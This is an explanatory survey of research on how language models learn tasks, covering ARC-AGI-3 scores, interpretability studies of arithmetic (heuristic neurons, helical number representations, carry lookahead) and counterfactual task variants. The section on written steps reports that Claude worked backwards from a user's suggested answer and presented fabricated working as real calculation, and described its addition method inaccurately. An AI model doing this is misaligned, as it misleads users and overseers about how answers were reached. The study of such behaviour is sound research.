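ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, uses newly designed games to give large language models tasks that are new to them. The games are turn-based and come without instructions, so a player has to try actions to find out what each one does and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games.

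When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score of any leading model was 0.50 percent, according to figures it revised in April. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded attempts and the models' written reasoning. In one common failure, a model correctly understood what a particular action did but drew a wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked.

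The results depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model keeps from earlier turns. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that no leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations.

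ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for both kinds of harness. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's scores, in percent, depended on the harness and on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

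| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best Standard score, 62.7 percent, is fairer to compare with other models' scores. The gap between the columns suggests that much of what GPT-6 Astra learned about a game was in its reasoning from earlier turns, and that its notes preserved only part of it. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to the score.

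Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 percent, according to results released in December 2026. The runner-up's system finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

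Such scores are good evidence of task learning, because a model that plays a new game without instructions has to infer the rules from the results of its actions. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels, so it probably did not succeed by blind trial and error.

The scores do not show how the model learns. It might know many game mechanics from training, such as keys that open doors, and work out by elimination which of them the new game combines. This would resemble the memorizing predictor, but with parts of games as the entries. Or it might infer a rule that no game in its training used. Even new games have familiar elements, because ARC Prize limits its games to basic knowledge that it expects any player to have. Wurgaft and colleagues could calculate what each method would answer for urns and linear functions and compare it with the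 transformer's output. Nobody can do this for GPT-6 Astra, because the list of its training tasks is not public and neither method has a formula.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes described game mechanics as logical rules and used a shorthand the model had invented to keep track of the game and plan its moves. This makes it less likely that the model was only matching a whole game to one from its training. But the notes do not show whether each rule came from storage or how the network arrived at it. Outsiders cannot read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, which made the highest scores possible.

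According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize also cautions that its closed games, in which the same action always has the same effect, do not capture the complexity of the real world. The competition entries may be more useful than GPT-6 Astra for studying mechanisms. According to Faisal, the winning systems are open source and run offline, so researchers could apply ablation and activation patching to the models inside them.

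## How language models add: many partial rules instead of one method

Arithmetic is easier to study than games, because researchers can generate every problem in a range and check every answer. Several groups have looked inside language models trained on general text to see how they get from "226 − 68 =" to "158". Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that the models combine many heuristics rather than storing the answers or following one general method. Each heuristic is a partial rule that narrows down the answer for some inputs.

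### The neurons behind 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3. They worked mostly on the smaller Llama, which has a single token for each whole number below 1,000. It therefore has to produce an answer such as 158 in one step instead of digit by digit.

The researchers first patched the attention heads and MLP layers one at a time, replacing their activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. Only a few heads mattered. Three separate heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign, where MLP layers then produce the answer. A probe could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 onwards, halfway through the network.

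Six attention heads and the MLP layers were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication took 20 heads. This circuit kept 96 percent of the full model's performance when the researchers replaced the output of every other part with its average. The figure measures how close the right answer's logit stays to the highest logit on problems the full model gets right, not the share of all problems the circuit solves.

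Within the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough. Many of these neurons showed simple patterns when their responses to pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 were plotted. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Neurons in the first MLP layer respond to features of single numbers, which later neurons can use. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68.

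A few rules of this kind can together determine the answer, though no single one does. Suppose one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results ending in 8, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only the range rule comes from the researchers' account of this problem, but they also looked for rules like the other two.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Rules that favour it |
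|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 248 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

The only number below 1,000 that satisfies all three rules is 158. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, each by a small and different amount.

Nikankin and colleagues used a program to sort the neurons into types, each defined by a rule. The program assigned a neuron to a type if the rule covered at least 60 percent of the problems to which the neuron contributed most. The types included ranges, remainders, digit patterns and problems with two identical numbers. Neurons of this last type raise the logit of 0 in subtraction. The program assigned 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator to at least one type. The researchers drew up the types after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that others might divide the neurons differently.

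### Why partial rules work on new sums

The range neuron can help with a subtraction that never occurred in training, because it responds to a whole band of number pairs. The new problem only has to fall within bands that the model learned from other problems. With numbers from 0 to 300, 45,451 subtractions have a non-negative result, and 4,216 of them, about 9 percent, have a result between 150 and 180. This one neuron is useful for all 4,216, whereas a table would use a separate entry for each.

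This also makes the mechanism less reliable than column addition. Each neuron has its own boundaries, and nothing guarantees that the rules together single out the right answer for every pair of numbers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama got 97 percent of additions and 96 percent of subtractions right, but only 84 percent of multiplications. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems with wrong answers had slightly more applicable neurons on average, though the researchers had expected that they might have too few. On those problems, the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was a little smaller.

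Nikankin and colleagues then ablated one type of neuron at a time and tested the model on 100 problems to which that type's rule applies and 100 to which it does not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on the problems to which the rule applies, and by less on the others. For each problem, they also ablated the neurons whose rules should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia, ablating 25 neurons per layer with applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero.

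These models fall between a table and an algorithm on the shared-cause test. The researchers could predict which problems would be affected, as a tester could after deleting an entry from the digit table for column addition. But removing one type of rule did only partial damage, because other rules still favoured the right answer. The three attention heads are used in every problem, but they only deliver the numbers and the operator, which a stored table would also need.

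Language models also seem to learn these rules differently from how small networks learn modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually, and ablating the relevant neurons ruined the answers at every stage. The researchers found no sign that these heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

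### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and described something much more orderly. The models represent a number $a$ roughly as a combination of nine functions:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

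Each value of $T$ places the numbers on a circle, with positions repeating every $T$ steps, and the linear term $a$ adds a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like the thread of a screw.

For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at position 6 and 59 at position 9. Adding the positions gives 15, which is position 5 after a full turn, so the answer ends in 5. The circle with period 100 gives 95. As in modular addition, one circle is not reliable enough, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, compared with 36 degrees on the period-10 circle. All four circles have 95 and 195 at the same positions, so only the line separates them.

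In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the first number's helix by patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number and inserted only the nine-function approximation of the original number's state. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for inserting the complete state, a vector of 4,096 numbers. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

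Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state. The helix is therefore more of a shared cause of addition than any single heuristic, though a large lookup table could also depend on it. The helix for the sum, which the later layers use, is better evidence that the model calculates. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, but they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as small networks trained on modular addition.

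When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was too low by exactly 10 in 45.7 percent of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 27.9 percent. For 36 + 59, these errors would give 85 or 105, which both have the correct last digit. A forgotten carry could explain the answers that are 10 too low, but then these errors should be more common when the units digits add up to more than 10, and they were not. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the last step, in which neurons that respond to the period-10 circle raise the logits of 85, 95 and 105 together.

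### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It examines the model's features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property of the input. One path uses features for the approximate size of each number to estimate a total in the low nineties. The other uses features for the last digits to find that the answer ends in 5, and 95 is the only total that fits both. The paper describes this second path as a kind of lookup table, with a feature that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

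The table entry covers only 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, those in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. But the same feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as lists of citations in which the model has to add a journal's volume number to its founding year to predict the year of publication. The shared-cause test checks for this kind of reuse. If both tasks use the feature, changing the last digit it promotes from 5 to 4 should make the model answer 94 for 36 + 59 and also get the last digit of the citation's year wrong.

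### One set of neurons, described twice

The three accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that Nikankin and colleagues would classify as responding to numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5 is, for Kantamneni and Tegmark, one that uses the circle with period 5. A range neuron can use the line or the circle with period 100. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1 percent of the neurons were enough to answer 80 percent of the problems, and that the inputs to these neurons rose and fell with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced these inputs with fitted formulas, the model kept about three quarters of its performance. So the helix may describe how the model represents numbers, while the heuristics may describe what individual neurons do with them. The two paths in Claude, one for rough size and one for the exact last digit, resemble the division between range neurons and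 neurons that respond to remainders.

Researchers still disagree about whether all the neurons contribute to one intermediate result. If layers 14 to 18 build a single helix for the sum, then GPT-J has a procedure with identifiable steps, even if it carries them out imprecisely. If each neuron instead pushes the answer in some direction independently, the "procedure" is little more than adding up logits. The helix for the sum explains GPT-J better than it explains Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified methods. They also say a model may combine this method with others.

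Either way, the method does not extend evenly to larger numbers the way carrying does. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, with numbers up to 99, and 23 percent in Nikankin and colleagues' test, with numbers up to 300. The prompts also differed, since Kantamneni and Tegmark told the model to output only a number, so the range is not the only possible reason for the gap. But they also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, with an abrupt change at 100.

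A transformer can do better at addition if it trains on little else. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small one to add six-digit numbers and worked out its method. They copied its weights into a larger network and trained that network on 80 percent subtraction and 20 percent addition. The larger network was accurate and used the copied circuits for both operations. In Llama 3, by contrast, about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operator are specific to that operator.

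### Looking one digit ahead

Longer answers are also difficult because a language model writes the leftmost digit first, whereas people add from right to left so that each carry is ready when they need it. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, the model must already account for the carry from the tens, which occurs only because the units also produce a carry.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one digit ahead when adding. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that ignores them has to guess between 3 and 4 for the first digit. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time. The models struggled with the first digit in exactly the problems where the tens add up to 9,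 whether or not a carry came from the units.

The rule also predicts how accuracy should fall as sums include more numbers. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the units can carry as much as 3 into the tens, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the rule gets the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time with two numbers and 88 percent with four. The accuracy of both models fell as predicted.

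Their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but 9 is the most common. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so if the digits are random and the model guesses in those cases, the rule should be right about 95 percent of the time. Gemma scored 97.1 percent without an example in the prompt and 98.0 percent with one, and Mistral scored 94.6 and 97.5 percent. The models seem to do somewhat better than the rule in three of these four cases, perhaps because they have a little information about the units. Probes for the units digit were less than 24 percent accurate when the models were about to write the first digit, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

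A rough signal would explain this. *The Shape of Addition* proposes that Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, estimates a continuous quantity for the carry into each column and then rounds it down. The quantity is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots,$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. For the hundreds in 147 + 293, $\Phi$ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, which safely rounds down to a carry of 1. For 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and a small error could push it below 1, which would lose the carry.

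Both accounts predict more errors when a column adds up to 9, but they differ on which of these problems are hardest. Neither 140 + 250 nor 147 + 252 has a carry into the hundreds, but $\Phi$ is 0.90 for the first and 0.99 for the second. The one-digit rule would fail equally often on both, while a noisy estimate should fail more often on the second. In 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, Qwen's errors clustered near the points where $\Phi$ crosses a whole number. The researchers also corrected many wrong digits by using probes to check the carry against the column sum, so the model often had the right information when it produced the wrong digit.

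The shared-cause test is hard to apply here because the evidence for the one-digit rule comes from error patterns and probes. Baeumel and colleagues did not remove or rewrite any part of the model that looks ahead. They found the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at a time. It failed on six-digit sums when a carry had to travel from the tens through the hundreds to reach the first group of three digits.

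### Larger models

Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models that were leading in 2025 and found that all of them were bad at adding two numbers once the numbers were long enough. Two kinds of mistake made up 87.9 percent of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 percent for GPT-5. In one, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways, so that the wrong digits line up. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10.

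The carrying mistakes largely fit a simple statistical model in which each borderline column goes wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. With $n$ such columns, the chance of avoiding these mistakes is $(1-p)^n$. Two random digits add up to 9 or 10 in 19 of 100 cases, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 borderline columns. If $p$ were 1 percent, the language model would make no carrying mistakes in these columns 83 percent of the time. This error pattern looks like that of a general method that occasionally fails, but a noisy estimate of the carry could also produce it.

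Nikankin and colleagues' results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama are the best evidence here about the inside of a larger model. The model got 99 percent of subtractions and multiplications right, yet ablating the neurons for the relevant heuristics still damaged its answers much more than ablating others. A larger model may thus become more accurate by acquiring more or better heuristics, without switching to a different kind of method. It is an open question whether the same explanations apply beyond addition. *Close enough?* (2026) examines whether noisy carries also cause errors in multiplication, since multiplication is repeated addition.

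### Answers with written steps

All these mechanisms concern models that answer immediately. A model that first writes out its working can do column addition from right to left. Each carry is then already in the text when the model computes the next digit, so the model does not have to work out carries in advance, and its heuristics only have to handle sums of single digits. In this way, a model whose weights contain only partial rules could carry out a complete algorithm.

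But the written steps may not be how the model found its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, with a carried 1, and not the two paths they had traced. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* also describes a problem in which Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude cannot calculate this cosine in its head. It worked backwards from the suggested 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, and wrote that down as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. In a similar problem that required only the square root of 0.64, Claude did calculate the root, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

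## Counterfactual task variants: changing the rules of a familiar task

The partial rules that language models use for addition fit numbers written in base 10. For example, the feature for inputs ending in 6 and 9 is useless in base 9, which has no digit 9. Changing the base therefore tests how much a model's success at addition depends on the numbers being in base 10.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a usual rule in each of 11 tasks but kept the method of solution the same. The tasks included addition, running Python programs, judging chess openings, finding chord positions on a guitar and solving logic problems. The researchers expected a model with a general method to do about equally well on the usual tasks and the changed versions, which they called counterfactual tasks. They expected a model whose method fits only the usual conditions to do worse on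 the changed versions.

### One sum under two rules

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function $f_w$ that gives the answer to an input under a set of conditions $w$. For addition, $w$ is the number base:

$$f_{\text{base 10}}(27+62) = 89, \qquad f_{\text{base 9}}(27+62) = 100.$$

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, with no carry. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes one nine with nothing left over, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the adder again writes 0 and carries 1, giving 100. Converting to base 10 confirms the answer. In base 9, 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written 100 in base 9.

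A model might answer 89 because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each model much easier questions under the same instruction. For addition, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18, for example, is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9. Half of the 200 questions for each base were about numbers ending in the base's highest digit, as 18 does in base 9, and half were about numbers ending in 0, where the base makes no difference. A model that always counted in base 10 would score about 50 percent in base 9. GPT-4 scored 90 percent, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2 scored 47.5 and 53.5 percent. Claude and PaLM-2 may therefore have failed at base-9 sums because they didn't understand the instruction, so GPT-4's results are the most informative.

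For the main test, the researchers drew 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers in each base. For bases other than 10, they left out any sum whose answer is the same in base 10.

### GPT-4's scores

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, on four of the tasks when the prompt asked it to think step by step. The last column gives its accuracy on the check of whether it understood the changed rule.

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Usual score | Changed score | Check |
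|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running Python programs | Positions count from 0 | Positions count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Placing objects on a grid | Usual directions | Directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |

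In Python, asking for position 4 of the string "qrstu" returns "u", because the count starts at 0. If the count starts at 1, the same request returns "t". Subtracting one from every number in square brackets does not always adjust for the change, because Python also uses square brackets to look things up by key. Wu and colleagues tested the models on 113 cases in which the two ways of counting give different outputs. They also asked GPT-4 to write programs instead of running them. On the 53 problems where the change matters, its success rate on a single attempt fell from 82.5 percent when counting from 0 to 40.5 percent when counting from 1.

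In the chess task, a model had to say whether the first four moves of a game were legal. Half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4 did barely better than that when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. The swap makes many familiar moves illegal. For example, a knight that starts on f1 instead of g1 can't go to f3, though moving a knight there is one of the most common opening moves in standard chess. GPT-4 always named the new starting squares correctly when asked.

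In the directions task, the model read where three objects stood in a room and had to give their coordinates. Guessing would get all three right about 17 percent of the time. GPT-4 scored only 9 percent, as one would expect if it often used the usual directions, which put every object in the wrong place. It also had to write out the changed directions in the same answer, and it always got them right. PaLM-2 was less accurate than GPT-4 under the usual rule but scored 91 percent with the directions turned around.

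### Common variants and more examples

Some of the changed rules are less unusual than others. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, whereas bases 9 and 11 are rare. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same sums in several ways, with these results in percent:

| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for steps | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
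| Step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, 1 example | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| Step by step, 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in the common bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. The researchers call this a memorisation-like effect. They found similar patterns in other tasks. When they swapped only north and south, GPT-4 still scored 71 percent on the directions task, perhaps because some plotting software draws its vertical axis that way. GPT-4 did slightly better with drop-D, a popular guitar tuning, than with the other altered tunings, getting about 31 of 120 chords right against 29 for the next best.

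In base 8, asking GPT-4 to work step by step lowered its accuracy from 82.3 to 60.2 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that similar drops in other tests may occur because a model has memorised the answers to particular questions without being able to derive them.

Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 addition from 38.6 to 88.4 percent, which reduced the gap to base 10 from about 60 percentage points to 11.5. The gains were levelling off, so the researchers doubt that more examples would close the gap. But stored answers can't easily explain the improvement, because 16 examples can show at most 0.3 percent of the 5,184 sums of two-digit numbers in base 9. GPT-4 must have already had most of what it needed to add in base 9 but failed to use it without the examples.

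When Wu and colleagues increased the length of the sums from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 83.4 percent in base 10 and from 74.0 to 9.1 percent in base 16. They take the slower decline in base 10 as another sign of memorisation, because longer sums are no harder for a system that has stored the answers. A system that calculated the answers could show the same pattern if it made fewer mistakes in the familiar base. For example, going from two columns to four would lower accuracy from 96 to 92 percent if the chance of error in each column were 2 percent, and from 49 to 24 percent if it were 30 percent.

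In "Reasoning or Reciting?", GPT-4 did better than chance on most changed tasks, and the same factors made the original and changed versions harder, which suggests that part of its ability carries over. The paper concludes that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum, and that models "often also rely on narrow, non-transferable procedures".

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute about analogies shows why the reason for a failure matters. If "a b c" changes to "a b d", then "i j k" should change to "i j l", because the last letter moves one step forward. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that language models solved many analogy problems as well as people did. Critics then gave GPT models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet. For example, if the prompt says that the alphabet begins x, l, q, d, m, b, and "x l q" changes to "x l d", then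 "q d m" should change to "q d b".

Damian Hodel and Jevin West (2023) and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) reported that GPT models did worse on these problems. Critics concluded that the earlier success depended on approximate retrieval, in which a model imitates similar problems from its training data.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled version also requires counting, which language models are known to do badly. To find the letter after m, the model has to count through an unfamiliar list to locate m. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8 percent of the time, though the letters were never more than two places apart.

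They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs. It used code to turn the letters into positions in the list, and solved the problems about as well as the people in their online experiment. When told not to use code, this version got 22.5 percent right, close to the 21.7 percent for GPT-4 without code, so the improvement came from running code rather than another difference between the versions. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step also helped, but it still did much worse than people. About 38 percent of the code-running model's errors followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, compared with 39 percent of human errors in earlier work.

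Critics could answer that the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Converting the letters to positions turns "x l q" into "1 2 3", and the training data may have included many number patterns like that. Webb and colleagues accept this description but point out that people also solve new problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 converted the letters and wrote the code without instructions to do so. They limit their claim to analogies and allow that models may rely on approximate retrieval in other areas, such as logic. Their experiment explains the failure on shuffled alphabets well but gives less information about how GPT-4 solves the resulting number problem.

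### Newer models

GPT-4's scores come from a version released in March 2023. Researchers have since run similar tests on newer models, with mixed results. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of all 11 tasks on models from 2026, so the size of the gap for current leading models is unknown.

In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) took simple calculations from a widely used set of school maths problems and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. For example, the plus sign might mean multiplication, every result might have 5 added to it, or two digits might trade places. A program chooses the calculations and the details of each rule at random when the test begins, so developers cannot train on the questions in advance.

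When the prompt stated the rule but gave no examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 83.7 percent of the time. Adding 512 examples raised its score to 96.4 percent. It could also infer the rule from examples alone, scoring 73.3 percent with 8 examples and 87.2 percent with 512. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4 percent with the rule alone but only about 47 percent with 512 examples and no rule. With neither a rule nor examples, most models scored about 20 percent, the share of problems where the usual answer happens to be right.

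Some of GPT-5's errors may come from unclear instructions. If the digits 2 and 8 trade places, 12 + 5 means 18 + 5, which is 23. The intended answer is 83, because the swap also applies to the result. The prompts described the rule only as an exchange of the two digits, often with a note about results. Examples would have removed the ambiguity.

O'Brien and colleagues also sorted the errors of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights. As the model received more examples, it gave fewer answers that would have been right in ordinary arithmetic and more that were wrong under both the old and new rules, because it was applying the new rule but making mistakes. For some rules, such as reversing the digits, it kept returning to ordinary arithmetic even after 512 examples.

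Training on familiar mathematics does not seem to help. After 64 examples, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights scored 34.7 percent, but a version trained for mathematics scored 20.4 percent, about what it would get by ignoring the changes. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model on eight of the nine changed rules and tested it on the remaining one. It improved clearly only when that rule was to change the sign of the result.

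Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking RL Evaluation*) tested two Qwen2.5 models that had been trained on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. They replaced a mathematical rule in some of the problems with an invented one. Accuracy fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the 3-billion-weight model and from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for the 7-billion-weight model. In one problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division, so that 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20 instead of 14, but the model used the usual order.

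Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95 percent of them solvable, so faulty questions can explain only a little of the drop. The larger model still applied the invented rule correctly in 41 percent of the problems, so Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the result definitive evidence that the model is a pattern-matching engine that recites knowledge. Replacing a rule in a competition problem can also change the method needed to solve it, which Wu and colleagues tried to avoid.

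In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Each model had 32 attempts at each addition and multiplication problem, in base 7 and base 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once. In base 7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40 percent of the problems.

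The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, got only 8 percent of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first attempt, but solved 98 percent of them at least once in 32 attempts. Luck can't explain this, because there are 587 possible answers and 32 random guesses would include the right one only about 5 percent of the time. The same model never solved a base-7 multiplication of numbers with seven or more digits.

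### From failing the variant to retrieving the answer

People who think that language models only retrieve stored examples often cite results like these. They argue that adding in base 9 takes the same method as adding in base 10 and is equally hard. When a model adds well in base 10 but badly in base 9, they conclude that it lacks the method and that its base-10 answers must come from storage.

Wu and colleagues admit that the two versions may not be equally hard. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 tend to have more digits. The second effect is tiny for two-digit numbers, where the answer has three digits in 61 percent of base-9 sums and 60 percent of base-10 sums. The choice of test questions matters more. The test leaves out sums with the same answer in both bases, so every base-9 sum in it involves a carry, while about 24 percent of random base-10 sums do not. But even if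 all 18 of GPT-4's errors in base 10 were on sums with a carry, it would still have got about 97.6 percent of those right, so the extra carries can't explain its score of 38.6 percent in base 9.

The steps a model has to take may differ more. If it knows only base-10 addition, it can convert the base-9 numbers 27 and 62 to 25 and 56, add them, and convert 81 back to 100 in base 9. This takes one addition and three conversions, and any of them can go wrong. Wu and colleagues discuss the same problem for melodies, where a model can recall a tune in its usual key and then move it to another. They argue that having to go through the usual version may itself be a sign of overfitting. That is fair, but needing the usual version is a sign that the model depends on the usual rule, and it doesn't show that the model has stored the base-10 sums.

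**Human performance.** The argument also assumes that a system with the method would do as well on the variant. People often do worse under unfamiliar rules, at least when they have little time. If someone quickly answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base 9, that doesn't show that they have only memorized base-10 sums. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but suppose that they have the underlying competence and would show it with enough time to think and revise. O'Brien and colleagues had no human comparison either, partly because of the cost. In the letter-string dispute, which did include human tests, GPT-4 matched people once it could run code.

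**Available effort.** A model may do poorly in a single short attempt because it had too little opportunity to use its method. Wu and colleagues treat worked examples as a possible way to let a model put in more effort, and note that a sizeable gap remained, though most of the gap in base 9 disappeared. Using code closed the gap with people on the letter strings, and repeated attempts accounted for most of the smallest model's improvement in base-7 addition. More effort did not help in base-7 multiplication, although Liu and colleagues limited the length of each answer, which may have cut off some long calculations.

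Even if the two tasks are equally hard, people do well on both, and no amount of effort helps the model, the model may still be computing its answers rather than retrieving them. The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues is an example. Its modulus is fixed at 113. Tested modulo 112, it would get only the sums below 112 right, about half of the total, because changing the modulus doesn't affect them. A tester who left out the unaffected cases, as Wu and colleagues did, would give the network a score of zero, even though it has a general procedure for its own task.

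The kind of error does not show whether a model looks up sums or computes them, either. A model that answers 89 when asked for 27 + 62 in base 9 may have looked up the base-10 sum. But Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition in GPT-J would predict such errors too, since none of the circles they describe has a period of 9. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 adds in this way, but the example shows that a model can fail in base 9 without having memorized complete base-10 sums.

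A strong habit can also hide an ability the model has. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that models often failed on famous puzzles altered to make them trivial, yet did better when the same easy logic appeared in a different setting. Failure on a variant of a memorised problem is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, and better evidence that memorised material interferes, which is part of what defenders of the retrieval claim believe.

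### Passing a common variant

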